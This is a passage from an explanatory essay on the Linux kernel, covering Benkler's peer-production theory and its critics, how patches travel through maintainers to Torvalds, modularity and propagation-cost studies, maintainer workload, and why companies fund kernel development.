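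Benkler replied that he and McGowan overlapped mainly on integration, which sometimes takes the form of a hierarchy even in peer production. Torvalds can refuse a stranger's patch but, unlike a manager, cannot order the stranger to write one. People still choose their own tasks, so the information gain remains. In practice, his authority differs less from a manager's than this suggests, because contributors soon learn which patches a maintainer will accept and stop writing the others.

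Benkler underestimated the work this hierarchy requires. He thought integration might take so little effort that volunteers would do it for very little in return, and he cited the people who did it for Linux as an example. On a project as large as the kernel, a single coordinator would be overwhelmed just by reading the messages. Better software can speed up that work, but experienced people still have to do the judging.

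Employment is a more serious problem for Benkler's account than Torvalds's authority. Many kernel developers now write patches as part of their jobs, so managers outside the project direct some of the work. In 2002 Benkler treated such developers as exceptions.

### The case for bureaucracy

Kreiss, Finn and Turner (2011), in *The limits of peer production*, went further and asked whether doing without formal management is good. They mainly criticised Benkler's later book *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) and the work of the media scholar Henry Jenkins. They drew on the sociologist Max Weber, who feared bureaucracy but also saw that it had replaced rule by kings and feudal lords, under whom people depended on the ruler's whims and their own family connections. A bureaucracy has written rules, hires people for their qualifications, and gives those it treats badly some way to complain.

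A volunteer project may lack all of that. Kreiss and colleagues give the example of Linux, where Torvalds has long been the "benevolent dictator", and argue that people excluded by such a leader can do little except leave. An informal group can also discriminate without any rule that an outsider could identify, whereas a company that refuses to promote someone because of her sex may have to defend itself in court.

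Those who argue that openness to contributions does not guarantee fair treatment are right, but they underestimate what people can take with them when they leave. Wikitravel was a travel guide that volunteers wrote on a company's website. Benkler's *Peer Production and Cooperation* recounts how its editors came to dislike the company's policies, copied everything they had written, as the licence allowed, and started again as Wikivoyage. Forking the kernel is legal too, but the people who leave would have to keep up with the thousands of developers who stayed. A large group's threat to leave is therefore much stronger than that of one contributor with a grievance.

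*Hacking Weber* (2014) offers another partial answer. It describes how criticism of secretive decisions in peer production can lead to formal procedures, with administrators who carry out the community's decisions and draw their authority from that role. It also finds that how well such criticism works depends on how much people know about who is taking part. Kreiss and colleagues themselves note that Wikipedia came to rely more on administrators as it grew. Peer production can evidently acquire some of the protections of a bureaucracy, but it then looks less like an alternative to bureaucracy.

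Kreiss and colleagues also object that peer production depends on the institutions it supposedly replaces. They cite a survey in which more than 90% of Wikipedia's administrators had at least some college education and 44.3% were students. Universities had trained these volunteers and were supporting some of them while they wrote. A volunteer project can therefore cost much more than its budget suggests, though this does not refute the information gain or the allocation gain.

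The political scientist Henry Farrell objected to the starting point Benkler shares with Coase. In a passage reposted by the P2P Foundation, Farrell argues that powerful people will probably block a more efficient way of working if it is inconvenient or unprofitable for them. A theory that only compares costs has trouble explaining this. Benkler conceded part of the point in 2017, writing that some firms may survive because patents and similar legal rights let them collect money, whether or not they are the most efficient way to innovate.

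### What Benkler changed

By 2017 Benkler no longer thought that transaction costs alone could explain peer production. Cheap communication had also made possible very efficient markets such as Uber and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small, fixed tasks for small payments. If lower transaction costs can lead to either Mechanical Turk or Linux, something else must account for the difference.

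Benkler's answer was tacit knowledge, which is what people know but cannot fully write down. An employee who leaves a firm after 25 years can write her successor a long memo, but the successor still won't know the firm as she did. Contracts and orders work well when the task is routine and everyone knows what a good result looks like. When nobody is sure what to build or who could build it, Benkler expects better results from letting many people explore, for many different reasons. This version of the theory is more precise, and it also implies that peer production should struggle with dull, predictable work, which any old and widely used program needs a lot of.

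The definition also changed. In *Peer Production* (2015), Benkler, Shaw and Hill define the practice by three features: groups set and carry out goals in a decentralised way, they draw on many motives, especially non-monetary ones, and they separate the running of the project from exclusive property and contracts. In Benkler's handbook chapter, about half of the motives in free and open-source software are non-monetary, compared with all of them on Wikipedia.

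Benkler says that paid and unpaid people can work together if the contracts that govern pay do not also govern the project. IBM can pay its staff to improve Apache, for example, without gaining the right to decide what Apache accepts. By contrast, users of Yelp, a customer review website, choose which restaurants to write about, but the company owns the site and can use its terms of service to control what they do there.

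The revised claim is easier to defend than the 2002 version because it allows for bosses as long as they do not run the shared project. It would be false of the kernel if a company that employs dozens of developers could get maintainers to accept a patch they would have refused from a stranger.

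## How do thousands of people change one program at the same time?

Only Linus Torvalds can add changes to the mainline, the official version of the kernel, and he cannot read them all. Version 6.19 took 70 days to develop and contained 14,344 changes, about 205 a day. Torvalds takes nearly all of them in batches from maintainers he trusts, and those maintainers take many of theirs from other maintainers. *How the development process works*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, calls this arrangement a "chain of trust" and reports that he personally chose only 112 of the more than 9,500 changes in version 2.6.38.

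### One patch from author to release

Suppose a programmer improves her laptop's Wi-Fi driver, the code that operates the Wi-Fi chip, so that it uses less battery power. Before submitting the change, she has to find out who is responsible for the driver. A text file in the kernel's source code, called MAINTAINERS, lists each part of the kernel with its maintainers, its mailing list and the files it covers. It labels a part "maintained" if someone looks after it and "supported" if an employer pays someone to do so. A small program searches this list and gives her the right addresses.

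She emails the patch to the wireless mailing list, where anyone can read and criticise it. Someone might point out that it fails on an older version of the chip, so she corrects it and sends it again. A minor fix can be accepted quickly, but arguments about a large change can last for years. Most maintainers also have other jobs. If nobody objects to a patch but nobody accepts it, the documented advice is to keep updating and resending it.

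Once the wireless maintainer accepts the patch, he adds it to his own copy of the kernel. The networking maintainers collect changes from him and others and send them all to Torvalds together. The chain rarely has more than two or three links.

Before that happens, the patch also goes into linux-next, which combines the maintainers' repositories to show roughly what the mainline will look like after the next round of changes. People can then test the changes together before Torvalds accepts them. Most of the work on a release is finished by then. Corbet (2025), in *Some 6.16 development statistics*, counted 11,451 patches waiting in linux-next when work on version 6.17 began, and the finished release had 13,089.

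Torvalds accepts new features only during the merge window, which lasts about two weeks and begins when the previous version comes out. On the busiest days, nearly 1,000 patches go in. He then publishes the first release candidate, a test version with the suffix -rc1, and from then on accepts almost nothing but fixes. He publishes a new candidate about once a week, and the last is usually between -rc6 and -rc9. In 2019, for example, the merge window for version 5.4 closed on 30 September, eight candidates followed, and the final version came out on 24 November. A patch that misses the window can go into the next one about ten weeks later.

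Torvalds decides when to release mainly by looking at regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. The developers aim to fix every one they know about, but most versions still come out with a few, because waiting longer would let more patches pile up for the next merge window and those would cause more regressions.

Suppose someone finds after the release that the programmer's change has broken Wi-Fi on an older laptop. The repair goes into the mainline first. A separate stable team then copies it into an update of the released version if the bug is significant. Version 5.2 received 21 such updates in about three months. Most versions get updates for only a little longer than one development cycle, but some get them for much longer if a maintainer has the need and the time.

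Drivers that don't meet the kernel's standards can start in a separate directory called staging. They must at least compile and come with a list of the work still to do. Maintainers eventually remove drivers that don't improve.

### What the names on a patch mean

Each patch carries a line that begins "Signed-off-by", followed by its author's name and email address. The line means that the author accepts the Developer Certificate of Origin. The project adopted this short statement in 2004, a year after the SCO Group, a software company, sued IBM, accusing it of putting SCO's code into Linux. The author certifies that she wrote the patch and may submit it under the kernel's licence, that she based it on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that she is passing on an unchanged patch from someone who made the same promise. She also agrees that the project may keep a permanent public record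 of the contribution.

The certificate gives the project a named person to ask if somebody disputes the code's origin, but it does not prove that the promise is true. An author may be wrong about whether her employer owns the code, for example. The certificate also requires much less of contributors than the Free Software Foundation's copyright assignments did, because kernel developers keep the copyright in what they write.

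A maintainer who applies someone else's patch adds a second Signed-off-by line. Other people can add a Reviewed-by line if they have examined the patch and think it is ready, or a Tested-by line if they have tried it successfully. Corbet found that 56% of the patches in version 6.19 carried a Reviewed-by line and 10% a Tested-by line. That leaves about 6,300 patches without a recorded reviewer, although the maintainer who accepted a patch may still have read it carefully. The lines also don't record how thorough a review was. One developer, Charles Keepax, reviewed 310 patches in 70 days, mostly for sound drivers.

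The kernel depends on a small group of people much more for accepting patches than for writing them. In Corbet's figures for Linux 6.19, the 20 most active authors wrote about 18% of the patches, whereas 20 maintainers added about 47% of the sign-offs on other people's patches. Five people added a quarter of those sign-offs. Jakub Kicinski, one of the networking maintainers, signed off on 991 patches, or about 14 a day. Apache, where 15 people made 83% of the changes, depended far more on a small group of authors.

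### What Git does, and what it misses

In 2005 Torvalds wrote Git, the program that keeps track of all these versions. Each developer has a complete copy of the kernel and its history, and can work on that copy without asking anyone. Git also records who wrote each change and can list the changes in one repository that are missing from another, so a maintainer can see what Torvalds has not yet taken. When Torvalds "pulls" from a maintainer, Git copies those changes into his repository and combines them with the rest.

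If two people have changed different lines of a file, Git can usually combine their work automatically. If they have changed the same lines, it stops and a person has to choose. But Git compares only the text, not what the code does. Suppose one developer changes a function so that it needs two pieces of information instead of one, while another writes new code elsewhere that still gives it one. The changes don't overlap, so Git combines them, but the result will not compile. Linux-next exists partly to catch such clashes while they are still easy to repair.

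### How the code keeps people out of each other's way

Clashes like these would overwhelm the project if most changes affected one another. The kernel's developers avoid this by dividing the code into parts that communicate through interfaces, which are agreed sets of requests and responses. A text editor requests the first 100 bytes of a document from the kernel in the same way whether the document is on a hard disk or a memory card. A general layer of the kernel passes the request to the code for the document's file system, which finds the bytes. Someone who writes a new file system has to supply functions for jobs such as opening and reading files, but does not have to change the editor or any other file system.

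Drivers are often even easier to separate. Torvalds sometimes accepts a driver for new hardware after the merge window has closed, because a driver that changes no existing code should not break anything that already works.

The kernel's outer and inner interfaces follow very different rules. Torvalds insists that a new kernel must not break user programs. If a program worked with the old kernel and fails with the new one, kernel developers treat the failure as a fault in the kernel, even if the program relied on undocumented behaviour. As a result, the developers of millions of programs don't have to follow kernel development or coordinate with kernel developers.

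Kernel developers don't promise to keep internal interfaces stable. They may change one whenever they find a better design, as long as they also repair the mainline code that uses it. In version 6.19, for example, Kuninori Morimoto contributed 459 patches, more than anyone else, largely by reorganising the sound code. A company that keeps its driver outside the mainline has to repair it each time an interface it uses changes. This gives the company a selfish reason to contribute the driver. The Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction* lists other reasons, such as automatic delivery to users and some influence over the kernel's direction.

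These divisions help developers work separately more than they protect the running computer from faults. Most of the kernel's parts share the same memory and privileges, so a serious bug in a Wi-Fi driver can still corrupt a file system's data.

### Modules as options

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied the economics of design at Harvard Business School, explained why modularity might also attract contributors. They treated each module as a financial option, a right that its owner does not have to use. When someone writes a new version of a module, the project keeps whichever version is better. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, estimated the value of a modular system by adding up the net value of these options and subtracting the cost of dividing the system into modules.

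Dividing a program into separate parts lets a project judge each change on its own. Suppose a program has ten parts and someone rewrites each one, with an equal chance of making the program better by 10 or worse by 10. If the parts are separate, the project can keep the good rewrites and reject the bad ones, for an average gain of 5 per part, or 50 in total. If the parts depend on one another so closely that the project must accept or reject all ten rewrites together, the good and bad ones mostly cancel out, and the average gain is only about 12.3. In this example, modularity adds nearly 38, before accounting for the work of separating the parts.

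Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *The Architecture of Participation*, used a theoretical model to argue that modular code also reduces free-riding, because it lets developers exchange work. Suppose two developers both want two features. Each feature is worth 10 to each developer and takes effort equivalent to 6 to write. If the features are separate and the first developer has written one, the second gains 4 by writing the other. Each then ends up with 20 − 6 = 14, instead of the 8 they would get by writing both alone. If the features are so entangled that one person has to write both, a developer who waits for the other to do it gets 20 without any effort. Even when the features are separate, the exchange is not guaranteed, because one developer can still wait until the other has written both.

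According to *The Architecture of Participation*, developers can often judge how modular a program is from an early, unfinished release. Raymond advised that a bazaar needs a program people can already run. It also helps if newcomers can improve one part of the program without understanding the rest.

### Conway's law

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that an organisation inevitably designs systems whose structure copies the way its members communicate. In one of his examples, a research organisation assigned five people to write one compiler and three to write another. The first compiler ran in five stages, and the second in three.

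The kernel seems to fit Conway's law, the idea that a program's structure mirrors the organisation of the people who build it. The networking code has its own directory, mailing list, maintainers and repository, and so do many other parts. But this resemblance does not show whether the developers wrote modular code because they worked in separate groups, or could work in separate groups because the code was modular.

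### Measuring how far a change can spread

In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2005), MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin made it possible to compare such structures numerically. For each program, they drew up a design structure matrix, a square table with one row and one column for every source file. If file A calls a function in file B, the table has a mark in row A, column B, which means that a change to B might require a change to A.

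Changes can also spread indirectly. Suppose a program has four files, where A uses B, B uses C, and C uses D. The full table looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | itself | direct | indirect | indirect |
| B | – | itself | direct | indirect |
| C | – | – | itself | direct |
| D | – | – | – | itself |

Ten of the 16 cells contain a link, so the *propagation cost*, which is the share of cells with a link, is 62.5%. This means a change to a randomly chosen file could affect 62.5% of the files on average, counting the changed file itself.

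A computer can find the indirect links by multiplying matrices. If M is the table of direct links, with 1 for a link and 0 for none, M² shows the links that take two steps and M³ shows those that take three. To get the full table, the computer adds these to M and a diagonal of 1s, then changes every positive number to 1.

The propagation cost depends on the pattern of links as well as their number. If A, B and C each use D directly and do not use one another, the program still has three direct links, but only seven cells contain a link and the propagation cost falls to 43.75%.

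MacCormack and colleagues compared a version of Linux with the first published version of Mozilla, Netscape's browser, choosing versions with a similar number of files. Linux was more modular. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than both its earlier version and Linux. So developers can make a program more modular later, even if it was first written in closed development.

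The 2006 journal version of *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* warned that companies that publish the source code of their closed programs will probably fail unless the code has an "architecture for participation". This may help explain why so few outsiders joined the early Mozilla project, although the missing Motif library was also an obstacle. A redesign also needs upkeep. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (2013) found that 21% of the files in Mozilla's later browser were highly interconnected, a share that had risen significantly after version 3.0. On average, a change to one file could indirectly affect more than 2,300 others.

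### Does code copy the organisation?

A browser and a kernel do such different jobs that their structures might differ no matter who wrote them. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, therefore compared pairs of programs that do the same job. A large, scattered group had written one program in each pair, and a smaller, close-knit team had written the other. If Conway was right, the scattered group's program should be more modular.

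| Type of program | Scattered group | Propagation cost | Close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system, similar size | Linux | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
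| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The scattered group's program had the lower propagation cost in every comparison. In Solaris, an operating system from Sun Microsystems, a change to an average file could affect about 2,700 files, compared with about 480 in Linux. Solaris had nearly twice as many files, but its size does not explain the difference, because the percentage of files that a change could affect usually stays the same or falls as a program grows.

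Berkeley DB had an open-source licence but only a handful of developers, who worked closely together. Its code was as tangled as that of the commercial programs, so an open licence evidently does not make code modular by itself.

Gnumeric, the open-source spreadsheet, had by far the highest propagation cost among the programs in the scattered column. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40% of the changes to it and four people about 70%, whereas the top four in Apache had made less than 25%. Although it was open source, Gnumeric was therefore closer to a small team's project, as Conway's law would predict from its tangled code. The tangled code may also have made the team smaller, because it was hard for newcomers to work on. The number of active contributors fell from more than 50 in a year to between 10 and 15.

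The same problem affects the whole study. Developers who rarely meet may create fewer links between parts because they talk less, which is Conway's explanation, or founders may deliberately make their code modular to attract volunteers. MacCormack and colleagues also suggest that volunteers choose the most modular programs. Since the study included only large, successful open-source projects, it could not show how many projects with tangled code had failed to attract volunteers. Its sample of five types of program is also small, though the differences it found are large.

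Propagation cost measures only how far a change could spread. A developer can rewrite the inside of a function without affecting any file that uses it, as long as the function still gives the same results. The measure may also miss some links, because kernels often call a driver through an address that is filled in while the computer is running, and a tool that reads only the source code can overlook the connection. Solaris and XNU use similar techniques, so it is hard to say whether the missed links make Linux look better than it should.

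The kernel's hierarchy may not contribute to its modularity. *How Artifact-Based and Authority-Based Coordination Affect Propagation Costs in Open Source Software* simulated groups that coordinate through people with authority, as the kernel's developers do, and groups whose members look at the existing code and add to it. The groups without authority generally produced code with lower propagation costs, meaning that a change to one part could affect fewer others. If that also holds outside the simulation, Linux is modular for other reasons, such as the design it took from Unix.

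### Changes that cross the boundaries

Some improvements affect code all over the kernel. If a developer changes a widely used memory function, the people responsible for file systems, networking and drivers may all have to accept patches, and those patches have to be merged in the right order. Changing everything at once would also conflict with much of the work waiting in linux-next.

Developers often avoid this by adding a new interface next to the old one. They convert the rest of the kernel a piece at a time and remove the old interface once nothing uses it. This is safer but slow. Version 5.16, released in January 2022, introduced "folios", a new way to track blocks of memory. More than three years later, Matthew Wilcox contributed 191 patches to version 6.16, mainly to convert a single file system, F2FS, to folios.

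Andrew Morton keeps a collection of patches called -mm, which began with memory management but also takes patches that don't clearly belong to any other subsystem. According to the Linux kernel documentation, about 5–10% of the patches in a typical release go through it. So the project still needs a few people who understand many of its parts.

### Can the maintainers keep up?

Maintainers have long worried about their workload. Slides from 2017 on the Linux Plumbers Conference website quote Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, complaining in 2006 that very few people reviewed code. In 2017 Michal Hocko said much the same about memory management, where the number of patches was growing faster than the number of reviewers. According to the slides, overworked maintainers burn out, and unreviewed code then gets into the kernel.

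Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *On the Scalability of Linux Kernel Maintainers' Work*, used the project's records from 2009 to 2016 to test whether maintainers' workloads were growing. They counted the files each maintainer looked after, the patches that changed those files, and the people who wrote the patches. When a file had several maintainers, the researchers divided its work equally among them. The number of maintainers had grown faster than the number of patches or patch writers, so the average workload had not increased, and in some areas it had fallen. The median maintainer was responsible for fewer than 1.5 patches a month.

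The work behind these averages is very unevenly distributed. About 10% of driver maintainers handled 80% of the work on drivers, while in memory management it took 80% of the maintainers to handle the same share. The complaints and the averages can both be right, because the busiest maintainers can be overwhelmed while most have little to do.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated what happens when more maintainers share responsibility for the same files. The amount they handled together grew roughly with the square root of their number, so each person handled less as the group grew. Four maintainers together handled about twice as much as one, with estimates from 1.8 to 2.3 times depending on whether the measure was files, patches or authors.

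That looks like a milder form of Brooks's Law, but the figures may not measure how much work maintainers could do. If a file attracts ten patches a month, appointing a second maintainer does not bring in ten more, so each maintainer's share falls to five even if both could handle 20. Zhou and colleagues also counted only patches that reached the mainline. Their figures therefore leave out time spent on rejected patches, which could be substantial for a maintainer who receives many bad ones.

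One way to spread the work is to let more people add patches directly to a maintainer's repository. The developers of Intel's graphics drivers gave 19 people this right. In the first year, 70% of all patches were added by the people who wrote them, according to *Maintainers Don't Scale*. *Linux Kernel Maintainer Statistics*, by the same developer, argues that the kernel's hierarchy is too steep. Torvalds said in 2015 that he had come to like having groups of maintainers, although many other developers were sceptical.

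In *Scaling open source communities*, Tan, Zhou and Fitzgerald (2020) linked the success of this approach to thorough testing before patches are added, strict review, and tools that reduce mistakes. They also used the connections between developers to suggest people in other subsystems who could take on the role, and checked their suggestions with those subsystems' maintainers. Sharing the right to add patches means they don't all have to wait for one person, but somebody still has to review the code.

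The share of patches with a recorded review rose in the year before the surge of AI-written patches in 2026. *Development statistics for 6.17* (Corbet, 2025) reports that 51.4% of patches in version 6.16 and 53.6% in version 6.17 had a Reviewed-by line, and the share reached 56% in version 6.19. The share with a Tested-by line stayed between about 8% and 10%. In version 6.17, 31 people each reviewed an average of at least one patch a day. These figures are reassuring about how many patches get a recorded review, but they don't measure how carefully reviewers read the patches or how many hours they worked.

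### How many newcomers stay

The project also needs new people who will eventually become reviewers and maintainers. More than a third of the 5,424 newcomers whom Corbet followed contributed to only one release. Another 16% contributed to two, but 32% contributed to at least four, and two people contributed to every release from 5.0 to 6.19. On average, about 271 newcomers arrived in each of 20 releases, and about 53 of them were still active three to six years later.

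People who leave after one release may still have done something useful. Someone who fixes a fault in their own laptop has no particular reason to come back, and Benkler's theory depends partly on projects being able to use such small contributions. But a maintainer may have to teach a newcomer the project's conventions before accepting even a short patch, and that effort is less worthwhile if the newcomer never returns.

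For this reason, the smallest contributions are not always welcome. Beginners often start by correcting spelling mistakes or code layout, but the Linux kernel documentation warns that experienced developers increasingly regard such patches as a distraction. Morton advises beginners to make sure the kernel runs perfectly on every machine they can get hold of, and to work with others to fix whatever goes wrong. Companies that want kernel developers can hire well-known ones, which is expensive and does little to increase the total number, or they can spend time training their own staff, who can later train others.

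## Who pays for the kernel, and why?

Companies pay for most kernel development. In Corbet's figures for version 6.19, people working without an employer's backing made 3.9% of the changes, and people whose employer he could not identify made another 9.8%. Volunteers therefore made between about 4% and 14% of the changes. Employees of 227 known employers made nearly all the rest, though some may have written patches in their own time.

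No company wrote more than about a ninth of the changes, and the ten most active together wrote 49%. These shares usually change little from one version to the next, but the share from developers whose employer is unidentified is growing. In version 7.0, it reached 11.7% and overtook Intel's 10.8%. Corbet's *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026) links this to the large number of newcomers.

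The ranking looks quite different for the maintainers who accept other people's patches. This table compares the two kinds of work for version 6.19:

| Employer | Share of changes written | Share of sign-offs on other people's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| AMD | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| Linux Foundation | 1.1% or less | 3.4% |
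| No employer | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Unknown | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Meta's staff wrote few of the changes but signed off on more of other people's patches than any other company's staff. Most of Meta's 1,544 sign-offs came from one employee, the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski. Without him, Meta's share of sign-offs would have been about 4%. Mark Brown made 946 of Arm's 1,171 sign-offs. Maintainers usually keep their role when they change jobs, so a company can gain or lose much of its apparent influence when one person joins or leaves.

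### Careers, fun and other private benefits

Economists have several explanations for why people write code that anyone can take for free. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) argued that programmers do it partly to impress future employers. A programmer can rarely show a closed program's code to another company, but anyone can look up who wrote a kernel patch. On this theory, people have the most reason to contribute when employers can see the work and judge their talent from it. We would therefore expect them to prefer famous projects and difficult problems, and to neglect dull jobs such as documentation.

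Il-Horn Hann and colleagues tested the idea on contributors to three Apache projects between 1998 and 2002. Contributing more did not raise people's earnings, but reaching a higher rank in the Apache community did, by 13% to 27% depending on the rank, even after the researchers allowed for work and programming experience. So employers seem to value other programmers' judgement of a contributor more than the amount of code he or she contributes. These results don't establish that people contribute in order to earn more.

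Contributors mostly give other reasons. *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005), by Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf, surveyed 684 developers from 287 open-source projects. About 45% named intellectual stimulation among their main motives and 41% named improving their skills, compared with 17.5% for professional status and 11% for reputation among other open-source developers. About 40% were paid for the work. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), by Marco Gerosa and colleagues, asked 242 contributors similar questions and found that reputation and social motives had become more common, but that learning and intellectual stimulation still mattered a great deal. Neither survey was limited to the kernel, and people may understate motives that sound selfish.

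Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh (2003) combined several of these motives in what they called the private-collective model. The economist Mancur Olson had set out the free-riding problem in 1965. As *Guarding the Commons* explains, von Hippel and von Krogh answered that contributors also get benefits that free-riders miss. Someone who writes a driver learns how the hardware works, may enjoy the puzzle, and ends up with code that suits their own machine. If those benefits outweigh the effort, writing the driver is worthwhile however many other people use it for free.

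This model predicts that people will mostly improve software they use themselves, as Raymond also thought. The model is hard to refute because almost any contribution has some private benefit. A salary also does not replace the other motives. Jens Axboe, who maintains the code for storage devices, worked for Facebook when he explained in Corbet and Kroah-Hartman's *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report* why he contributed. He listed enjoyment first, then the satisfaction of having his code run on billions of devices, and only then that it was his job.

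### Why competitors pay for shared code

Many companies fund Linux because it complements something they sell, meaning it makes their product more valuable. Suppose a customer will pay $1,000 for a processor and an operating system together. The chipmaker can charge at most $700 for the processor if the operating system costs $300, but up to $1,000 if the operating system is free. Competition will probably force the chipmaker to pass some of that saving on to the customer.

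Intel and AMD compete to sell processors, but both gain from a good free kernel. Each also wants Linux to run well on its own chips, and has more reason than anyone else to write the code that makes this possible. Hillarie Prestopine, an Intel vice president, says that contributing to projects like the kernel ensures that they "evolve in ways that support the needs of our customers". Microsoft sells a rival operating system but also rents out servers that run Linux, and it made 3.0% of the changes in version 6.19.

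The complement strategy can hurt companies that sell closed software. In a model by Gambardella and von Hippel, summarised in *Profitability of Open-Source Software Product Development* (2026), firms further down the supply chain may profit from open-sourcing software because it takes sales from a closed supplier and lowers their own costs. *What to share, when, and where* (2022) describes a company that was paying a high price for closed infrastructure software. It wrote a replacement and released the code, partly to strengthen its position in negotiations with the supplier.

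Other companies contribute mainly as users. If a company spends $1 billion a year on its servers, a patch that makes them 0.1% more efficient saves it $1 million a year. If the company kept the patch to itself, it would lose the free maintenance that mainline code gets from other developers, including competitors.

Maintaining code privately gets expensive. Boysel and Lawson (2026), in *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution*, surveyed 567 organisations for the Linux Foundation, a company-funded non-profit. About 45% maintained private forks of open-source programs. The 238 that gave details averaged 86 forks, each taking about 60 hours of work per release. That comes to 5,160 hours per release, or $258,000 at $50 an hour. Small organisations averaged 147 hours, while those with more than 5,000 employees averaged 11,152.

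Respondents put the benefits of contributing code at 3.6 times the cost on average. That figure may be unreliable, because no more than 165 organisations answered any of the questions about benefits and costs, and the Linux Foundation wants companies to contribute. Boysel and Lawson also used an economic model to estimate that the 100 largest contributors gained $23.2 billion from the $3.9 billion they invested between 2018 and 2025. They inferred the benefits from how much companies contribute, which partly assumes that the spending was worthwhile.

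### The volunteer's dilemma

Free-riding can be a problem even when a repair is worth more to each user than the work it takes. Each user would rather do the work than go without the repair, but would prefer that someone else did it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose each of *n* identical users gains *v* if anyone fixes a bug, and anyone who fixes it bears a cost *c* smaller than *v*. They all decide at the same time without talking to each other. Let *q* be the chance that any one user waits instead of fixing the bug. A user who fixes it gets *v* − *c*. A user who waits gets *v* unless the other *n* − 1 users all wait too, so waiting is worth *v*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average.

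If one choice were better, every user would make it, and then it would no longer be the better one. So in a stable situation where everyone behaves alike, the two choices must be worth the same, which gives *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*v*. The chance that nobody fixes the bug is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). This table shows the results when the fix costs a fifth of what it is worth to each user:

| Number of users | Chance that a given user fixes the bug | Chance that nobody does |
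|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

More users make the fix less likely, but the chance that nobody writes it never exceeds 20%, the ratio of its cost to its value. The problem is therefore mild when the cost is small relative to the value, but if a fix cost each user 90% of what it was worth to them, the chance that nobody wrote it would approach 90% as the number of users grew. Users can also waste effort by duplicating work. With two users and the original 20% ratio, there is a 64% chance that both write the fix.

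Real users differ in their costs and benefits. *Open Source Software* (Johnson, 2002) models these differences, which can reverse the result. Suppose each user's cost is equally likely to be any fraction of the benefit between 0 and 1, and users know only their own figures. Those with the lowest costs relative to their benefits fix the bug. The chance that nobody fixes it is 25% with two users, about 14% with ten and 3% with a hundred, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom the fix is very easy or very valuable.

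Johnson also studied why some useful programs never get written. His model includes only users who can program, and a program that would help millions of non-programmers may be worth little to anyone who could write it. He also found that whether a modular design increases development depends on whether the number of developers exceeds a critical size. Baldwin and Clark's argument that modularity reduces free-riding may therefore apply better to the kernel than to a small project.

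Differing needs also give users a reason to contribute. Bessen (2008) argues that a standard product cannot meet every need when software is complex, and that sellers do not always offer custom versions. Users of open-source software can make their own changes and share them, which improves the program for others. A company that needs the kernel to handle an unusual network card gains little by waiting for someone else to write the code if no one else uses that card.

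The dilemma is weaker still when companies pay the developers, because a company counts the benefit across all its machines or customers. If a $50,000 repair is worth $200,000 to one large company, that company will pay for it alone and come out $150,000 ahead. Others can then use the repair for free, but this doesn't stop the company from making it.

Companies can also find out whether someone else will act. The MAINTAINERS file labels code "supported" where an employer is already paying for the work, and developers can ask on a mailing list who is working on a bug. The dilemma remains for code that nobody looks after and no large company needs, such as a driver for a fifteen-year-old laptop.

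### What the Linux Foundation pays for

A company that sells hardware has a good reason to pay for drivers, but a weaker reason to pay for work that helps everyone equally, such as reviewing strangers' patches. The kernel's networking developers publish statistics on reviewing. *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)* (2026) gives contributors a review score, roughly the number of patches they reviewed minus the number they posted, so people who post more than they review get a negative score. This puts some pressure on free-riders, though they can ignore the score.

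The Linux Foundation pays for some of the shared work directly. It employs Torvalds, so he does not have to work for a company that might want favours from him. It also employs Greg Kroah-Hartman, who leads the team that maintains stable versions. In version 6.19, he added 406 of the 441 sign-offs that foundation staff gave to other people's patches. The foundation pays a few people in central positions, and other employers pay for nearly all of the programming. The foundation also runs many other projects, and the kernel accounts for only a small part of its spending.

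Companies that share costs through a foundation can solve problems that none of them would solve alone. If 100 companies each pay $500 towards a $50,000 repair that is worth $10,000 to each of them, every company gains $9,500. But each would do slightly better by letting the other 99 pay, and anyone can use Linux without joining the foundation.

Companies seem to join open-source foundations partly for benefits that non-members don't get. Those in Boysel and Lawson's survey named networking and brand recognition as key benefits, and put the total benefits at 4.8 times the cost. The Linux Foundation has an obvious interest in that result. Still, it fits von Hippel and von Krogh's model, since companies that pay for publicity and contacts also help to pay for a kernel that everyone can use. Security-critical projects with less prestige often struggle to find such sponsors.

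### How much is it worth?

*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School, gives the best-known estimate of what open-source code is worth. The Linux Foundation sponsored the paper, which uses a census of open-source code in companies' products and data from BuiltWith on the code that companies' websites use. It estimates what it would cost to pay programmers to write that code again.

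The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation* reports two values for widely used open-source packages. Rewriting them all once would cost $4.15 billion (the supply-side value). If every company that used a package had to write its own version, the total cost would be $8.8 trillion (the demand-side value).

The second figure is over 2,000 times larger because it counts the same code again for each company that uses it. For example, a package that costs $1 million to write and has 2,000 corporate users adds $1 million to the supply-side value and $2 billion to the demand-side value.

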